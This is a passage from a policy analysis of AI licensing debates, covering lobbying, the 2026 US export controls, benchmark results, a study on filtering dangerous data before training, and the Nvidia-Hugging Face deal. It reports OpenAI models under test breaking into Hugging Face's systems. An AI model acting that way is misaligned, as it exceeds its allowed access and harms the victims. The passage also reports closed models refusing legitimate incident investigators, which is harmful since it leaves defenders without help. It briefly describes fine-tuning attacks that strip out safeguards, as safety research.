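|---|---:|---:|
| Falcon | $0.8 million | 250% |
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 2% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $320 million | 0.6% |

Requiring a license for every model would have made Falcon three and a half times as expensive and hardly affected OpenAI. If the requirement had started at 10²⁶ operations, Falcon's developers would have paid nothing, and anyone who could afford the largest training run could have afforded the license. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weak against the companies' 2023 proposals, which exempted smaller models, but stronger against the framework of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which had no such threshold.

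The exemption also drew criticism from the other side. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain scale.

A new company might also wait months for a license without knowing whether it would get one, and investors might prefer a company that already had one. Howard objected that a licensing board would decide who could build a model as good as the best existing one. But much of the concentration in the AI industry had other causes. Farshchi told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft invested in startups on condition that the startups spend the money on using the investor's computers. He and Delangue recommended public funding for the National AI Research Resource, a shared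 pool of computing similar in purpose to LAION's proposed facility.

A license can also favor incumbents by imposing duties that continue after release, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a model. Open developers cannot carry out these duties, so they would have to stop publishing weights to comply. Howard noted that an open model could not offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, even with identical training, because anyone could fine-tune the open one.

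These duties favor closed developers over open ones, whatever their size. Meta could easily have paid for audits, but neither it nor a university could have recalled a published model. In 2023 the leading companies kept their best models closed, so they would have benefited.

The problem with this objection is that it rests on the same fact as the case for regulation. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is openly released, which worried Matheny and is also why open developers cannot meet a duty to withdraw a dangerous one. His recommendation to test the largest models before publication avoids part of the conflict. Open developers can run these tests as well as closed ones can, and have to give up open release only if the model fails.

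### Disagreements among supporters of openness

Many of these objectors signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which was published in October 2023 and gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories included Ng, LeCun, Narayanan, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, LAION's Jenia Jitsev, two people from Hugging Face, executives of the French AI company Mistral, and an employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

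The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control of foundation models could protect society. They warned against rushing into the wrong kind of regulation, but did not mention licensing or say which rules they would accept. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The comparison is incomplete because people who have downloaded an open model's weights can keep using a flawed version after its developer corrects it.

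They also acknowledged that they disagreed on how developers should release open models. Hugging Face's *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, a submission to the British Parliament, describes release options ranging from fully closed to fully open, each with drawbacks, and recommends many kinds of safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote that open-source AI needs guardrails. Howard put more trust in broad access, though he agreed that open source was "not a silver bullet".

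Open developers disagreed about the pause. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed the letter, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023). A fake signature from LeCun also appeared on it for a while. LAION, whose data helped train Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, published its petition against slowing down in the same week. The halt would have affected Stability AI little in the short run, since it had no model as powerful as GPT-4.

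## Records, measurements and incidents: how the objectors' claims have fared

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

Well before Altman asked American senators to require licenses, OpenAI had lobbied European officials for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported this from documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Most of the lobbying happened in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That June, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would bring requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that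 would have applied the label to systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted to be able to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." OpenAI may not have caused the change, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and LAION's letter of April 2023 had also asked Parliament not to treat every foundation model as high-risk. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, which is close to what Delangue and Howard recommended.

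Incumbents and open developers wanted much the same thing on this law. That weakens the theory that OpenAI sought heavy regulation to keep rivals out, because a company with that plan had little reason to fight the heaviest rules proposed. It does not quite refute the theory, since Altman told the senators that licenses should apply to much more powerful future models. A company can want light rules for its current products and still want licensing that keeps rivals out of the market for later ones.

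Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. These are the opinions of a small group, not a record of what lobbyists did, but the experts' main fear looks more like what happened in Brussels than like a licensing board that shuts out startups.

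Later writers disagree about how likely the second kind of capture is. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats the risk as more serious, because officials who don't understand a fast-moving technology must rely on the dominant companies for expertise. Open developers had the same worry in 2023, and it applies whether the resulting rules are too weak or too strict.

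### Altman's reversal on government approval

On 8 May 2025, almost exactly two years after he had asked for a licensing agency, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which had published its own licensing plan in 2023, agreed and warned against pre-approval requirements, including at state level.

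Cruz had asked a leading question, and Altman did not reject every rule. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense to him and that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he kept to the new position in June 2026, when the question was less loaded, urging Congress to fund more testing of AI models and not to make companies win approval before releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

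OpenAI had dropped the idea of licensing by 2025, when its open competitors were much stronger than in 2023. If it had wanted licenses chiefly as a defense against those competitors, it should have wanted them more by then. Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and later changed his mind. Or he may have told each set of senators what they wanted to hear, since the Republicans who ran the committee in 2025 opposed regulation. The second explanation supports the objectors' distrust of OpenAI, but not their claim about why it called for licenses.

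### The American controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States got something like licensing anyway. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but in effect the public lost access altogether. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

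*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts this history and adds that on 8 July Axios reported the administration's "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Adam Conner, who wrote it, made the same case in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, which dates the return of Anthropic's models to 1 July. Because Conner wrote both articles, they count as one opinion, and the Center opposes the administration. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, also calls the program a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

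Anthropic's two models were off the market for 19 days, and OpenAI waited about 12 days for approval, while smaller companies and open developers carried on as before. In the short run, this was the opposite of what critics of licensing had predicted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation.

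A few lost weeks are weak evidence about who gains over several years, though. The critics expected delay, fixed costs and familiarity with officials to protect large companies from newcomers, and the new system involves plenty of familiarity with officials. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The organization Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Conner says it is still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A startup that can't read the rules is worse off than a company that has already been through a review. In September Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Axios,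 2026).

The controls also differ from every licensing proposal of 2023, because Congress passed no law to create them and nobody outside the process knows the standard a model has to meet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a strained basis for the order against Anthropic. The administration could have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created that category. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but not in this way.

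If that suspicion is right, the system rewards companies on good terms with the president, whatever their size. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who restricts one company's model and approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Kapoor and Narayanan had feared that licensed companies would gain influence over the government, but the events of June look more like the reverse.

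Both developers could comply because their models were closed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models can work only at certain chokepoints.

### Exam scores and the parrot comparison

Some of the objectors thought the pause letter exaggerated what language models could do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as stitching together pieces of text from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Critics of AI hype often concluded from this that such models would fail on hard questions whose answers were not in their training data.

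Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of that conclusion. Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, with thousands of short-answer, checkable questions written by specialists in many disciplines. The organizers tried each question on leading models and discarded those the models could already answer. They also kept some questions private to catch models that had memorized the public ones. The best score on the full set in the paper was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

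The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the organizers' way of choosing questions lowered the early scores. Neither difference comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points in under two years. The practical version of the parrot claim was wrong. No exam can settle the separate philosophical question of whether a model understands the meaning of its answers, and the paper's warnings about training data and biased output don't depend on that question.

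The scores don't show that GPT-4 justified emergency measures in March 2023. The exam did not yet exist, and GPT-4o, a later and better model, scored only about 3% on it. No company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 in the six months the letter proposed for a pause. Luccioni and Mitchell therefore had a reasonable case about the models of that spring, though the signatories better predicted where the models were heading.

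### The gap between open and closed models

A rule aimed at the most capable systems hardly affects open models if they stay far behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The change in method accounts for part of the difference, and benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it with those tests in mind. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

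Leading open models trail leading closed ones by months, which supports Delangue's claim that open developers can compete and weakens the idea that concentration was inevitable without government help for small companies. The short lag also undercuts the companies' assurance in 2023 that licensing would leave open developers alone, because a threshold that catches only today's leading closed models will catch the leading open ones within a year unless regulators raise it.

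Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that licensing the most powerful models would gain a few years at most. Restrictions that cover only closed models, or only American ones, as the June controls on Fable did, may gain a few months before anyone can download something comparable.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Howard's point that anyone can fine-tune away a model's safeguards held for most open models, because developers usually wait until after the main training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would have no such knowledge to recover.

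Their filter used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, with about 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models' biological knowledge with questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and their other abilities with ordinary benchmarks. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biological texts the filter had removed.

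The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the existing methods the team compared them with. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This study is the best experimental reply to the claim that open release and safety can't go together, and open developers did much of the research. Stella Biderman, a co-author, had signed Mozilla's statement in 2023. But the filtered models could use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The attack was also small, at 300 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of the original training, and a determined group could use more. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with models already in circulation.

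Filtering training data would probably work less well against hacking than against biological threats. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is a fairly small part of a training set, but an attacker's skills are mostly those of a good programmer, and few developers would filter those out. Fears about hacking, rather than biology, prompted the June controls.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION had told governments that public access to training data would make AI safer. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory tested LAION's best-known dataset in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used LAION's automatic safety scores to narrow down more than five billion entries, then compared digital fingerprints of the suspect images with those of known images of child sexual abuse, so nobody at Stanford had to look at them. He found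 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. It removed 2,236 links with help from child-protection organizations and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It could not recall copies that others had already made.

By releasing the dataset openly, LAION spread links to illegal material among an unknown number of researchers and companies. Thiel could find the links only because the dataset was public, and no outsider could have run the same check on the data behind OpenAI's image models. But his audit came more than a year and a half after the release, and openness gave little protection until then. LAION could have had the same comparison done before releasing the dataset. *Stochastic Parrots* had warned in 2021 against collecting web data on a scale that nobody could properly document, and the episode supports that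 warning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. American closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate, so the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

Howard had predicted that defenders would need full access to powerful models, and the victim of this attack did need it. The refusals probably came from safeguards that can't easily separate investigators' requests from intruders', because both ask about the same weaknesses. A closed developer could solve much of this problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted service. But a team in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply for one, whereas it can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

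The cause of the break-in fits the objectors' views less well. The models belonged to a closed developer that was still testing them, so a rule covering only public release or only customers' uses would not have applied. Anderljung and colleagues had argued for licensing development partly because of risks during internal use and testing. The Center for American Progress cites the "rogue model hacking incidents" disclosed in the summer of 2026 as grounds for a law on frontier models. The incident is evidence for keeping capable open models available to defenders and for supervising laboratories more closely before release, and a government could do both.

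### Nvidia and the open-weights letter

Also in July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, co-wrote an open letter in favor of open weights, which other industry leaders joined. He later wrote, summarizing the letter in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), that open weights broaden access to AI and help to distribute leadership in it "across companies, institutions and communities". LAION, a small non-profit, had said much the same in 2023. Nvidia, however, is the world's most valuable company and sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains customers when more organizations run their own models.

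On 3 September Huang announced that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining its employees. Huang said Delangue had approached him. He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. The platform then held more than 3 million models, 15 times as many as Delangue reported to Congress in June 2023.

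The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals, according to a 28 October article citing Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A years-long investigation of Nvidia's conduct is also under way. By 29 October the department had not announced a formal challenge or a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review, according to a Taiwanese summary of press reports (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). On 4 December the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

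Huang's departure from his post on 12 November was an early test of his promises. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy without him, because he had actively defended open models, and Delangue restated his own commitment to them. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days later. His absence had no lasting effect, but it gave developers reason to wonder how much of the platform's openness depended on one executive.

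Nvidia's purchase arguably gives those who argued that a few companies should not control AI a new reason to worry, but it also shows a gap in their remedy. Publishing weights takes control of a model away from whoever made it, yet most developers still find those weights on one website and run them on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could not take back copies people have already downloaded, and other sites could host the weights, but it could decide which models are easy to find, which run smoothly on rival chips and what hosting costs. Objectors who warned about OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in 2023 said much less about Nvidia, which supplied all three.
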